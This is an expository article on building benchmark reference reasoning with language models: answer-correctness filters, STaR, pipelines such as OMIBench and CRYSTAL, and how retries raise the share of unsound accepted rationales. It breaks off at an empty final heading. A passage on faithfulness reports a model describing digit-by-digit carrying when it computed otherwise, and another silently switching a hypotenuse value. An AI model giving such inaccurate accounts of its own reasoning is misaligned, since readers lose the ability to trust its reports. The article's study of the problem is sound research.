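# Selecting model-generated reference reasoning by answer correctness

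## What reference reasoning is and why builders filter it by the answer

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers use to compare language models. Most benchmarks score only a model's final answer, by matching it against the gold answer, which is the answer the builders count as correct. Some also score the reasoning the model writes to reach its answer, which researchers call a rationale or a chain of thought. To score a rationale, a builder usually needs a worked solution to compare it with, and stores one, called the reference reasoning, with each question. Experts sometimes write the reference reasoning by hand. Often a language model writes it, and the builder applies a mechanical check called the answer filter. The builder keeps the text if its final answer matches the gold answer, and otherwise discards it and has the model try again.

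A small question shows what this check catches. Which fraction equals 16/64: (A) 1/3, (B) 1/4, (C) 1/6 or (D) 3/8? The gold answer is B. Suppose a model writes three rationales.

- **Division.** Both numbers divide by 16. 16 ÷ 16 = 1 and 64 ÷ 16 = 4, so the answer is 1/4, option B.
- **Cancellation.** There is a 6 on the top and a 6 on the bottom. Cancelling the sixes leaves 1/4, option B.
- **Slip.** Both numbers divide by 8. 16 ÷ 8 = 2 and 64 ÷ 8 = 6, which gives 2/6, or 1/3, option A.

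The division rationale is sound because its steps are true and together support the answer. The cancellation rationale is unsound because a digit is not a factor. Canceling digits the same way turns 12/24 into 1/4, but the correct value is 1/2. *Automated Generation of Anomalous Cancellations* (Ekhad, 2017) gives 16/64 as a case of getting the right answer by the wrong method, and notes that R. P. Boas had studied such cases extensively in 1979.

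The answer filter removes only the slip, because division and cancellation both end in B and the filter checks nothing else. Of the two faulty rationales, it arguably removes the better one, since the slip follows a proper method with one arithmetic error, while the cancellation follows a method that fails on almost every other fraction. A rationale that passes the filter without being sound is a false positive. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) used the term this way for model solutions with a correct final answer but incomplete or incorrect reasoning.

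### Why a benchmark stores reasoning

Builders go to this trouble because a right final answer is weak evidence of good reasoning. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists several ways a model can be right without reasoning well: it may have memorized the answer, relied on a spurious correlation, or made errors that cancel out. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from well-known benchmarks. One question asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof, and anyone who has seen the phrase "appeal to ignorance" can answer it from memory. Another asks where Sammy might go if he wanted to be where the people were. The option "populated areas" is so close in meaning to the question that a model can pick it by word association.

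The problem persists on harder questions. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, observed that training on final answers had brought language models close to the maximum score on mathematics competitions that ask for a number, such as AIME. These models still often wrote invalid proofs and often accepted invalid proofs as correct.

So a builder who wants to know whether a model reasons well has reason to check its steps, and a reference gives the builder something to compare them with. But the builder then accepts the reference reasoning because its answer is right. This is awkward, because the builder has already decided that a right answer proves little about a tested model's reasoning.

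### Why models write it

The reason is mostly cost. For *Classroom Final Exam* (2026), 17 experts with at least a master's degree spent 945 hours on screening, revision and quality checks, and 449 questions came out with human-verified reasoning. That is about two hours for each surviving question. The ByteDance team behind *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (2026) recruited PhD students and paid 2,500 RMB per annotated question, plus 350 RMB for each item that a reviewer audited. (The fee bought the question, its answer and the supporting documents as well as the reasoning.)

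Gold answers are much easier to find than worked solutions, since exams and competitions publish the answers but often not the solutions. Chen, Luan and colleagues (2026) found in *OMIBench* that most competition datasets leave out worked solutions, and had a model draft the missing ones for people to correct. A benchmark builder in this position has thousands of questions with known answers and a model that can write a plausible solution to most of them in seconds, and can easily check whether each solution reaches the known answer.

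Model-written reasoning is not always good enough to serve as a reference. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a benchmark in which models infer formulas from pictures of physical fields, has reference reasoning for only 1,500 of its 15,000 questions. Its builders tried to cover more questions by having models imitate the existing rationales, but the results contained invented visual cues, inconsistent logic and gaps. The builders found these faults hard to filter out.

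### STaR, where the procedure comes from

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) set out the procedure that later builders adapted in *STaR* (short for "Self-Taught Reasoner"). They used it to train a model, not to build a benchmark. The procedure is a loop that starts from a language model, a large set of questions with gold answers, and about ten worked examples that include rationales.

1. Show the model the worked examples followed by a new question, so that it writes a rationale and then an answer.
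2. Keep the rationale if the answer matches the gold answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, put the gold answer into the prompt as a hint and ask for a rationale again. Keep the new rationale if it ends in the gold answer, and delete the hint, so that the stored text looks as if the model had written it unaided.
4. Train the original model on everything kept.
5. Go back to the first step with the newly trained model, and stop when accuracy no longer rises.

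The first pass is blind generation, in which the model sees only the question *x* and draws a rationale *r* from p(*r* | *x*), in the paper's notation. The hint pass is answer-shown generation, in which the model also sees the gold answer *y* and draws *r* from p(*r* | *x*, *y*).

Zelikman and colleagues added the hint because the loop otherwise stalls. A question that the model never answers correctly contributes no training text, so the model learns nothing from it. They also tried sampling more often and with more randomness, but rejected this because it produced more solutions with correct answers but incorrect reasoning, and the models they trained on the results were worse. *AdaSTaR* (2025) records that some later variants nevertheless drop the hint and draw more samples. Generating repeatedly and discarding whatever fails a test is called rejection sampling. *Beyond Rejection Sampling*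 (2026) describes its usual form in training today as drawing several solutions to a problem and keeping those with correct final answers.

Zelikman and colleagues tested STaR by training GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each. In the final round, the model produced accepted rationales for 78.2% of the training questions without seeing the answer, and for another 8.5% when given the answer as a hint. The trained model reached 72.5% accuracy, against 60.0% for the same model trained on answers alone. Twenty crowdworkers also ranked rationales for questions the model had answered correctly, and were 74% more likely to prefer STaR's rationales to human-written ones. The researchers took this as a sign of how hard it is to get good rationales from people, not as evidence of human-level reasoning. In one version of the human-written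 dataset, the sentence "Rivers flow trough valleys" appears over 400 times.

The filter rests on the assumption, stated in the STaR paper, that rationales leading to correct answers are better than those leading to incorrect ones. This is probably true on average for most tasks, but it does not guarantee that any particular accepted rationale is sound. STaR approximately maximizes the expected value of 1(*ŷ* = *y*), a reward that equals one when the model's answer *ŷ* matches the gold answer *y* and zero otherwise. The rationale does not appear in that expression. Training can tolerate some unsound rationales because text that is better on average may still improve a model. They are a bigger problem in a benchmark, which uses each reference individually as the standard for its own question.

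Zelikman and colleagues published some of the bad rationales that passed the answer filter. In one question, roughly, a squirrel ran up to its home, and the model had to say where the small dog was likely to be barking. The model wrote that the answer must be a place where a small dog would bark, that squirrels are not small dogs, and that the answer is therefore "tree". No step is false, but the steps have nothing to do with trees, which is why soundness requires support as well as truth. In another question, Billy is waiting for his wife to arrive from France. The model wrote that people can wait for flights at an airport, then gave the gold answer, the train station. This rationale came from an experiment in which training included some hinted examples, and the model had apparently learned that the hinted option is always right, whatever the argument before it.

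Zelikman and colleagues also warn that the filter lets through many poor rationales on tasks with a high chance of guessing right, such as yes/no questions. They left filtering these out as an open problem. On a five-option question, a random guess is right 20% of the time, and simple heuristics such as similarity of meaning raise this to about 30% on CommonsenseQA. In multi-digit addition, a wrong step nearly always produces a wrong sum, so the filter catches it.

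Suppose a model reasons soundly on 50 of 100 yes/no questions, and on the other 50 writes irrelevant text and picks an answer at random. The filter accepts the 50 sound rationales and about 25 unsound ones, so a third of the accepted text is unsound. With five answer options, only about 10 unsound rationales pass, and the unsound share falls to a sixth. If the answer is a long number, almost none pass. Real models do not guess at random, so the true shares will differ, but they clearly depend a great deal on the number of plausible answers.

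### Soundness and faithfulness

A reader may distrust model-written reasoning because it is unsound, meaning the text does not support the answer, or because it is unfaithful, meaning the text does not show how the model reached it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they guided the model's decision.

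Either property can occur without the other. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, added 36 and 59. Internally, the model relied in part on something like a lookup table for sums of numbers near 36 and near 60. When the researchers asked how it had found the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying. That account was unfaithful, but it would work well as reference reasoning for 36 + 59. *State over Tokens* (2025) similarly argues that the text can be a valid path to the solution without being the computation that the model performed. Conversely, if a model cancelled the sixes in 16/64 and wrote down that it had, its rationale would be faithful, but no benchmark should store it. Barez and colleagues also accept that a faithful rationale can be wrong, since a model can itself reason incorrectly.

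Some text fails on both counts and still passes the filter. Barez and colleagues give an example in which a model calculates the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model miscalculates the hypotenuse as 16 cm, then uses 13 cm in the sum without mentioning the change. Its final answer of 30 cm is correct, but following the written steps would give 33 cm.

Faithfulness and soundness also require different tests. To test faithfulness, Nwadike and colleagues propose changing a step that should affect the answer and seeing whether the model's answer changes, which requires running the model. Soundness, which they call validity, can be tested with only the question and the written reasoning. A checker can redo the arithmetic, test each constraint or run a formal proof through software. Where no mechanical check exists, Nwadike and colleagues allow grading against a rubric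 but treat the result as weaker evidence.

The distinction between faithful and sound reasoning matters for STaR's hint pass, which shows the model the answer and so invites post-hoc rationalization, meaning reasoning written to support an answer that was already fixed. Zelikman and colleagues point out that even without seeing the answer, a model could settle on an option immediately and then write a rationale to justify it. Working backwards counts against the reasoning's faithfulness, but the reasoning may still be sound, just as a teacher who writes a solution with the answer key open may write a flawless one. However, showing the model the answer makes a matching final answer much weaker evidence of sound reasoning, because the model can copy it.

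Soundness matters more than faithfulness in a benchmark reference, because a grader, often another language model, will compare other models' steps with it. Faithfulness is essential to someone who reads a model's reasoning to understand or monitor that model. But if a benchmark stored a rationale that cancels the sixes in 16/64, the grader could mark down a model for dividing by 16, whether or not the model that wrote the reference had really cancelled the sixes.

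## How benchmark builders generate reference reasoning

In Zelikman and colleagues' STaR, a single model wrote every rationale. It first tried each question without seeing the answer, and was shown the answer only if it failed. Benchmark builders who borrow the procedure have to decide again which models write the rationales and when those models see the answer, and they have made quite different choices.

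1. Choose the generator, meaning the model or models that will write the rationales.
2. Decide whether the generator sees the gold answer.
3. Sample one or more rationales for each question.
4. Apply the answer filter.
5. If no rationale passes, sample again, show the answer, give the question to a person, or drop it.
6. Check the surviving text for more than its final answer.
7. Store it with the question, usually divided into steps.

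Few builders do all seven. Those who show the generator the answer often skip the answer filter.

### One generator or several

The simplest approach is to use only the strongest available model. *Evaluating MLLMs with Multimodal Multi-image Reasoning Benchmark* (Cheng, Xu et al., 2025) used GPT-4o to write references for MMRB, a set of 4,750 questions that each come with several images. *MME-CoT* (Jiang, Zhang et al., 2025), a benchmark of step-by-step visual reasoning, also used GPT-4o to draft its reasoning. *MM-THEBench* (Huang, Yao et al., 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro for 1,340 questions about images and videos. Using a single generator keeps costs low and the style uniform, but the model's systematic errors then affect the whole set.

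Testing the same model that drafted the references may also give that model an advantage. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the reference steps for MM-THEBench, and people then revised them. Its own steps matched the references better than any other model's, scoring 49.4 against 46.2 for GPT-5, although GPT-5 answered slightly more of the image questions correctly. Gemini may reason more clearly, but it is hard to know how much of its lead comes from having written the first draft.

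Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought as a Lens*, tried to avoid this. They drew the generator for each sample at random from GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, none of which they evaluated in their main experiments. (In an appendix they did go on to test GPT-5. Its agreement with the references was the same as GPT-5-mini's, at 78.6 out of 100, so there was no visible advantage.)

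Barrios and Jin (2026), in *Beyond Final Answers*, went further for CRYSTAL, a benchmark of 6,372 questions about images. They had four open-weight models from different families each write reasoning for every question, on the theory that models with different designs are less likely to make the same mistake. They kept commercial models out of the generation stage so that they could test GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash against references that neither had helped to write. Some of the open-weight models they tested are smaller relatives of the generators, so those tests are less independent of the references. Using four generators also multiplies the compute needed, and the builder must reconcile four rationales for each question.

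### Whether the generator sees the answer

In blind generation, the model cannot copy the answer, so a match is better evidence. The reasons for showing the answer are mostly practical. The builder gets text for every question, including those the model cannot solve, and reviewers may have less to fix. Jiang and colleagues prompted GPT-4o with both the question and the gold answer because, they report, this gave more accurate rationales than the question alone. They give no figures for the difference.

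The choice probably matters less in Jiang and colleagues' pipeline than elsewhere, because GPT-4o's text was only an aid to the human annotators, who wrote the references themselves. They wrote them as lists of key steps, defined as the steps a solver must take to reach the answer. When GPT-4o had not produced a reasonable rationale, the annotators solved the question on their own. When a question had more than one solution, they had to write out every method. The benchmark has 837 reasoning questions and 3,865 key steps, of which 2,667 are conclusions and 1,198 describe something in the image.

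Cheng and colleagues relied on the model more heavily. They gave GPT-4o the images, the question and the gold answer, and asked it to write three distinct solution paths, labeling each step as one of six types, such as logical reasoning or arithmetic. They describe no answer filter or retries. Seventeen annotators then checked the steps against the images and the gold answer, and corrected errors.

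The annotators in that review corrected at least one step in 1,198 of the 4,750 questions, or about 25%. They spent roughly 200 hours in total, or about two and a half minutes per question, and each question had several reasoning paths and an average of six images. They probably missed some errors, so 25% is probably a lower bound on the share of questions with a faulty step. The request for three distinct paths also had limited success. Dividing the benchmark's 68,882 steps by its reported average of 4.83 steps per path gives three paths per question, but Cheng and colleagues count only 1.93 distinct solutions per question on average, so many of the paths were apparently variants of one another.

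For CRYSTAL, too, all four generators saw the gold answer, making their reasoning post-hoc rationalization by design. Barrios and Jin's prompt for photographs of everyday scenes asked for "a short list of atomic evidence checks that justify the provided answer" and forbade the models to repeat the answer word for word in any step.

#### Fixing the steps before showing the answer

A generator that is given the answer can produce whichever steps lead to it most smoothly. In *From Answers to States*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) addressed part of this problem for ChemCoTBench-V2, a chemistry benchmark of 5,620 questions. Before any generator was given an answer, they decided which steps a rationale must contain.

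Guo and colleagues first collected reasoning that models had written without the gold answer. A language model summarized the recurring kinds of step, and chemists kept only those that were meaningful, stable and checkable by rule. The remaining steps became a template for each type of task. To rank three sets of reaction conditions by yield, for instance, a rationale has to name the class of reaction, pick the deciding factors, compare the conditions in pairs and then build the ranking. After fixing the templates, Guo and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 the question, the gold answer and the template to fill in.

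The template keeps the answer from influencing which steps appear, but the answer can still influence what the generator writes in them. For example, a model given the product of a reaction can pick a reaction type to fit it. Guo and colleagues rely on later checks to catch this.

Guo and colleagues' ranking task also shows how answers can leak into the questions. To make references easier to verify and repair, they listed the three sets of conditions in order of yield, so the correct ranking was always 1, 2, 3. Any model could have scored perfectly by repeating that order. They therefore shuffled the labels in the final set and recomputed the rankings. Each of the six possible orders now occurs between 30 and 39 times in the 200 questions.

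#### Giving part of a solution

*Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* (2026), a paper on training, tests a compromise in which a model receives the first 80% of a human-written solution but not the rest, which usually contained the final answer. The paper compares this with ordinary blind sampling on 4,428 competition-style mathematics problems. Guided sampling solved 70.82% of them and blind sampling 68.58%. The two methods solved somewhat different problems, with 5.85% solved only by guided sampling and 3.61% only by blind sampling. Together they solved about 74%.

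Part of a human solution gives the model a sound approach but leaves it some of the reasoning to do, so a matching answer is still some evidence that its reasoning is correct. The drawback is that this method requires human solutions, and a builder who had them for every question would have little need to generate references. It might suit a builder whose solutions are correct but terse or skip steps.

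### Sampling and filtering

*A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes two tests that researchers use in rejection sampling. One compares the output with known labels, such as the gold answer to a mathematics problem. The other uses a learned verifier, a model that estimates the output's quality. Benchmark builders can apply both in turn, starting with the label comparison because it takes less compute.

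Wang and colleagues generated reference reasoning on a large scale for multiple-choice science questions. They wanted references with one, two, three or four intermediate steps before the conclusion. Their procedure had four stages.

- The pool of three models wrote more than 15,000 candidate rationales.
- Wang and colleagues discarded every candidate whose predicted answer did not match the gold answer. The word "predicted" implies that generation was blind, since a model that already has the answer has nothing to predict.
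- A judge model scored each remaining rationale from 1 to 10 for readability and for logical coherence. Those with an average above 8.50 stayed, which left roughly 2,000.
- The researchers read these in small batches, looking for rationales that were readable, coherent and free of repetition and filler. They ended with 1,024.

About one candidate in fifteen became a reference. Wang and colleagues do not report a count between the two stages, so we can't tell how much of the cut came from wrong answers and how much from low judge scores. The final set contains exactly 256 rationales of each length, which suggests that the researchers were filling a quota. The last cut is therefore hard to read as a failure rate, because some of the rationales they left out may have been good. They call the references "human-preferred" based on their own reading, and they collected no preference ratings from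 anyone else.

*What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) uses a much simpler version to study what kinds of reasoning a model needs to decide whether a document supports a claim. GPT-4o-mini wrote one rationale and a yes/no verdict for each of 30,400 examples. The researchers kept the 24,100 examples where the verdict matched the dataset's label and checked 100 of those rationales by hand.

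They used the rationales to study the datasets, not to score other models, but the pipeline shows the drawback of allowing a single attempt. It dropped about 21% of the examples, which are presumably harder than average or have doubtful labels. The analysis therefore covers only the claims that GPT-4o-mini judged correctly. A benchmark built this way would have the same bias and tend to lose the questions that best separate strong models from weak ones.

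The answer filter also depends on the gold answer being right. While reviewing MMRB, Cheng and colleagues' annotators found 355 wrong gold answers in the source datasets, about 7.5% of the total. On such questions, an answer filter throws out sound rationales and keeps only unsound ones. A generator shown the wrong answer does no better, because its prompt directs it to argue for something false. Repeated failure by a strong blind generator can therefore be a sign that the gold answer needs checking.

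Builders can also make the filter stricter by changing the questions. *MMReason* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) rewrote multiple-choice questions as open-ended ones to reduce guessing, and kept only questions with a single clear answer. In a trial on MathVista, an existing benchmark, removing the options lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 63.8% to 40.8%. Yao and colleagues did this to get better test questions, and their reference steps, which cover a subset of the questions, came from people with some help from a GPT model. But a builder who rewrote the questions before generating references would also get a filter that let through fewer guesses. Matching answers would be harder, since the filter must recognize that 0.25 and 1/4 are the same answer.

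### When no rationale passes

Sampling several attempts recovers some of the questions that a single attempt would lose. If a model's pass rate on a question is *p* and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts reaches the gold answer is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With 16 attempts, that chance is 97% for a question with a 20% pass rate, about 56% at a 5% pass rate, and about 15% at 1%. Extra attempts therefore help much more with questions the model sometimes solves than with those it almost never solves. They also make it more likely that a lucky guess will be accepted as reference reasoning.

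Sixteen is the limit that Chen and colleagues set for OMIBench, their benchmark of olympiad questions with several images, which is the clearest example of a builder retrying until an answer matches. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote up to 16 candidate solutions for each question, and Chen and colleagues kept those with the correct final answer. If none of the 16 was correct, they showed the model the gold answer and had it write a solution again. (They describe the first 16 as written "given the reference", which is ambiguous. Since the gold answer enters only at the second stage, the first was presumably blind.)

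This is STaR's two-pass design with a larger budget for the first pass and human revision afterwards. Experienced annotators corrected errors in the retained rationales, added missing steps, cut repetition, and rewrote any rationales that were fundamentally flawed. At least one other person audited each question. Chen and colleagues estimate that the automated stage reduced human effort by about 20%. This modest saving suggests that checking and repairing a model's olympiad solution takes nearly as long as writing one.

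Barrios and Jin instead started again after a failure. Their generators already knew the gold answer, so a failure in CRYSTAL means that the reasoning did not satisfy a checker. Each question went through four phases.

First, the four models each wrote a list of small reasoning steps. Barrios and Jin set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to 1.0 so that the lists would vary. Together, the models usually produced 20 to 60 steps. Second, software converted each step into a vector representing its meaning, linked steps with similar vectors, and treated each linked group as one idea. It kept the most typical wording from each group and put the resulting steps in order. In one example, this reduced 48 candidate steps to 8.

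Third, a fifth model, Molmo-72B, checked whether the combined list contradicted itself, made unexplained jumps, made claims that the image did not support, or failed to reach the gold answer. A list that failed went back to the first phase, where the generators tried again with fresh random seeds, for at most two attempts. Fourth, a trained annotator applied the same four tests and could edit the steps. If the annotator rejected the list, the question also went back to the first phase. Fewer than 5% of the questions needed another round. Barrios and Jin do not say what happened to a question that used up both automated attempts.

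They compare the second phase to voting, in which an answer that several models agree on wins. The comparison seems too generous because, as they describe it, every group contributes a step to the list, so a claim that only one model made stays in as a group of one. Merging removes duplicates but not errors that only one of the four models made. It can also combine steps from different methods into a solution that no model wrote, which leaves a lot for Molmo-72B and the annotators to catch.

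Other builders pass failed cases to people or remove them. Jiang and colleagues' annotators solved the questions that GPT-4o had failed. Huang and colleagues let annotators mark a question as too complex after working on it for five minutes. The researchers then reviewed each marked question, rewrote it if it was ambiguous or wrong, and deleted it if it was beyond what they meant to test. Guo and colleagues inspected conflicting references by hand or excluded them.

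Dropping a question is the cheapest option, but it biases the benchmark toward questions the generator can already answer. Showing the generator the answer keeps the hard questions, but their references are then the ones that most need checking. Having a person write the solution avoids both problems. Because the blind passes will have handled the easier questions, the builder would need to pay for this only on the rest, where expert time is probably most useful.

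### Checks beyond the final answer

All of these builders checked more than the final answer, using different methods and very different amounts of effort. A judge model, like the one Wang and colleagues used, can read thousands of rationales with little effort. But a rationale can be readable and coherent without being sound, as when someone reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the sixes.

Rule-based checks are more dependable in subjects that allow them. In ChemCoTBench-V2, the generator had to put each step's content in a fixed field, such as a count or a molecule in standard text notation. Guo and colleagues could then use chemistry software to check whether a molecule was valid, whether its ring count was correct, or whether atoms were missing after a reaction. They kept a reference only if software could extract all its fields and the reference passed these tests.

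To test the rules, three chemists judged the steps in a random sample of 300 reasoning traces. The rules agreed with the chemists' majority verdict on 87.4% of steps, close to the chemists' 90.1% rate of agreement with one another. Most disagreements came from tasks with several valid routes, such as working backwards from a product to its ingredients. This is good evidence that the rules are about as reliable as a chemist on the steps they cover. Guo and colleagues do not report how often the chemists found a step correct, so the agreement rate does not measure how many stored references are sound.

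Human review varies most in depth. Huang and colleagues' annotators spent about 120 hours on MM-THEBench, a little over five minutes per question, about twice the time that MMRB's annotators had. They could revise, add or remove steps. The researchers then sampled 10% of each annotator's work and discarded all of that annotator's work if more than 30% of the sample broke the guidelines. They also required a failure rate below 30% for the finished dataset. That limit is lenient for text that will serve as a standard, although the actual rate may have been much lower.

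### The stored reference

Benchmark builders rarely store the generator's text as written. Jiang and colleagues kept only short key steps. CRYSTAL stores an ordered list of steps for each question, with 11.6 steps on average and as many as 42. Guo and colleagues stored filled-in templates, and Wang and colleagues stored a set number of steps followed by a conclusion. The form determines what a scorer can later compare. If the reference is a short list of necessary steps, a tested model is free to take its own path between them, but a scorer using a list of 42 steps can count many harmless omissions as faults.

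It would also help to record how each reference was produced: which model wrote it, on which attempt, whether that model had seen the answer, and what a person changed. In OMIBench, for example, someone reading the final text could not tell whether a model had matched the correct answer on its first attempt without seeing it, or Gemini had written the rationale with the answer provided. Builders have this information during generation and could keep it with almost no extra effort.

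The table below compares the pipelines. "Unclear" means that the builders' description does not settle the point.

| Pipeline | Generator | Saw the gold answer? | Attempts | If nothing passed | Human checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | One of three models, at random | No, by implication | Over 15,000 in total; limit per question unclear | Unclear | Researchers read about 2,000 and kept 1,024 |
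| Cheng and colleagues (MMRB) | GPT-4o | Yes | One request for three paths | No answer filter; annotators corrected errors | 17 annotators reviewed 4,750 questions |
| Barrios and Jin (CRYSTAL) | Four open-weight models | Yes | At most two before human review | Unclear | Trained annotators reviewed 6,372 questions |
| Guo and colleagues (ChemCoTBench-V2) | GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes, after the template was final | Unclear | Manual inspection or exclusion | Experts refined templates; three chemists audited 300 traces |
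| Jiang and colleagues (MME-CoT) | GPT-4o, as an aid | Yes | Unclear | Annotators solved the question | Annotators wrote all 3,865 key steps |
| Chen and colleagues (OMIBench) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Apparently not at first; yes if all attempts failed | Up to 16, then again with the answer | Annotators rewrote flawed solutions | Annotators revised the rationales; a second person audited every question |
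| Huang and colleagues (MM-THEBench) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unclear | Unclear | Researchers fixed or deleted questions marked too complex | Annotators reviewed every question; researchers sampled 10% |
| *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* | GPT-4o-mini | No | One | Researchers dropped the example | Researchers checked 100 of 24,100 |

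## What repeated sampling selects

Builders who generate reasoning without showing the model the correct answer allow between one and 16 attempts per question. Extra attempts produce references for more questions but can lower the average quality of those references.

### What the filter does to one question

Take one question and a generator that works without seeing the gold answer. Let *s* be the share of its attempts that are sound, and let *g* be the chance that an unsound attempt reaches the gold answer anyway. Assume for now that the gold answer is right and that every sound attempt reaches it. Then a fraction *s* of all attempts pass the filter because they are sound, and a further fraction (1 − *s*)*g* pass although they are not. The unsound share of the accepted rationales is

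(1 − *s*)*g* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*g*).

The denominator is the pass rate. When *s* and *g* are both 0.5, the formula gives one third, as in the earlier yes/no example.

A random guess among four options gives *g* = 0.25. For a question with a numerical answer, *g* may be closer to 0.01. The table shows the unsound share of accepted rationales for an easy question and a hard one.

| | *g* = 0.25 | *g* = 0.01 |
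|---|---|---|
| Easy question (*s* = 0.8) | 6% | 0.2% |
| Hard question (*s* = 0.05) | 83% | 16% |

Filtering raises the share of sound rationales in every one of these cases. On the four-option questions, the share rises from 80% to 94% for the easy question and from 5% to 17% for the hard one. Passing the filter multiplies the odds that a rationale is sound by 1/*g*, which is 4 for a four-option question and 100 when *g* is 0.01. The hard question starts with odds of 1 to 19, so a rationale that passes is still probably unsound with four options but probably sound when *g* is 0.01.

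*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), a study of language models that check solutions, measures a filter's benefit as its precision (the share of accepted solutions that are correct) minus the share that were correct before filtering. By that measure, the four-option filter's benefit is 14 percentage points on the easy question and 12 on the hard one. The benefit peaks at 33 points when a third of the attempts are sound, so the filter helps most on questions of medium difficulty.

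### The accepted text as a conditional sample

Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, give another way to see what the filter selects. They treat the rationale as a latent variable, meaning a quantity that the training data leaves out and that has to be inferred. A model gives each possible rationale *r* for a question *x* some probability p(*r* | *x*). The probability that it gives the answer *y* is the sum of p(*r* | *x*) over every rationale that ends in *y*. Sampling blind and keeping only the rationales that end in the gold answer then amounts to drawing from p(*r* | *x*, *y*), the model's own distribution over rationales given that the answer came out as *y*. (The STaR paper uses the same notation for showing a model the answer in its prompt. That is a different distribution, since a model that has seen the answer may write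 text it would almost never write blind.)

The filter removes every rationale with a wrong final answer but doesn't change the relative frequencies of the rest. Suppose a model reduces 16/64 by cancelling the sixes three times as often as by dividing the numerator and denominator by 16. Both methods give 1/4, so the invalid cancellation will also be three times as common among the accepted rationales.

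Phan and colleagues used this idea to build TRICE, a training method related to STaR. They report that the model sometimes generated correct answers for the wrong reasons, but that this did not seem to stop it from improving on most tasks. They did not formally evaluate the quality of the rationales, so their good results are not evidence that the accepted rationales would make good references.

### Retrying one question

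Letting the generator try again after each failure does not affect the quality of the reference for a question with fixed *s* and *g*. The attempts are independent and the filter applies the same test to each, so a rationale accepted on the tenth attempt is as likely to be unsound as one accepted on the first.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves an exact formula for systems that answer a question by sampling many solutions and submitting one that a checker accepts. The same formula applies here. The probability of ending with a correct solution is the probability that at least one attempt passes, multiplied by the share of passing attempts that are correct. Only the first factor depends on the number of attempts. On the hard four-option question, the chance of getting a reference rises from 29% with one attempt to 74% with four and more than 99% with 16, but any reference obtained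 still has an 83% chance of being unsound.

Iyengar's proof also shows that picking at random among the accepted attempts is equivalent to keeping the first. Drawing 16 rationales and storing a random accepted one therefore gives no better a reference than stopping at the first accepted one.

### Retrying a whole benchmark

Across many questions, retrying changes which ones receive a reference. Suppose a benchmark has 100 four-option questions, 70 easy (*s* = 0.8) and 30 hard (*s* = 0.05).

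With one attempt per question, the easy questions yield about 59.5 references, 3.5 of them unsound, and the hard questions yield 8.6, 7.1 of them unsound. Of these 68 references, 16% are unsound. If the builder instead retries each question until an attempt passes, all 30 hard questions get a reference, and about 25 of those references are unsound. The unsound share of the whole set rises to 29%.

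| Attempts allowed | Questions with a reference | Unsound references | Unsound share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68 | 11 | 16% |
| 2 | 83 | 16 | 20% |
| 4 | 92 | 23 | 24% |
| No limit | 100 | 29 | 29% |

Of the 32 references that retrying adds, about 18, or 57%, are unsound, a much higher share than among the 68 the builder already had. If *g* is 0.01 instead of 0.25, retrying raises the unsound share of the whole set from 0.7% to 5%. That is a larger proportional increase than when *g* is 0.25, but 5% is probably tolerable, although each hard question would then need about 17 attempts on average.

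With one attempt, each question counts toward the set in proportion to its pass rate, while with unlimited attempts every question counts equally. Phan and colleagues describe the same difference between STaR and TRICE. By their derivation, STaR in effect weights each question by its pass rate and so tends to neglect the hard ones, while TRICE is designed to weight all questions equally. By the end of training on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, TRICE could produce a rationale with the right answer for about 99% of the training questions, compared with 80% for STaR. A benchmark builder has good reason to want the hard questions too, but a matching answer is least informative on those.

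The effect of retrying depends on how much difficulty varies between problems, and for real models it varies widely. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, solves an average problem from the MATH dataset 27% of the time. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would solve 96% of them. Given the measured rates for individual problems, ten attempts would solve only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Most of the later attempts therefore go to problems that the model has little chance of reasoning through soundly. Switching to another model may not help much, since the solve rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B, which is from a different family, have a correlation of 0.80 across problems.

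#### Evidence from code

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) observed the effect directly in programming, where a short list of tests serves as the answer filter. They had each model write 200 solutions to every task in HumanEval, a set of small programming problems. They accepted solutions that passed the original tests, then ran a much larger set of tests on them to find the false positives.

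The false-positive rate rose with the number of attempts allowed. This surprised Stroebl and colleagues at first, since each attempt is independent of the last, but they attribute it to differences in task difficulty. Models solve the easy tasks within a few attempts, and false positives are more likely on the tasks that remain. The rise was dramatic for Llama-3.1-70B and gradual for the Code Llama models, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

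Stroebl and colleagues also found that weaker models had more false positives among their accepted solutions. This follows from the formula if weaker models have a lower *s*. A builder can therefore lower the unsound share by using a stronger generator, but not by sampling more attempts from a weak one. These results concern programs that fail on unusual inputs, not written arguments, so they support the mechanism more than any particular error rate for rationales. Stroebl and colleagues also note that the difference between models comes largely from a subset of tasks with poor tests. In the terms used here, *g* varies from question to question, and a few questions with a high *g* can account for much of the unsound share.

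### Late successes

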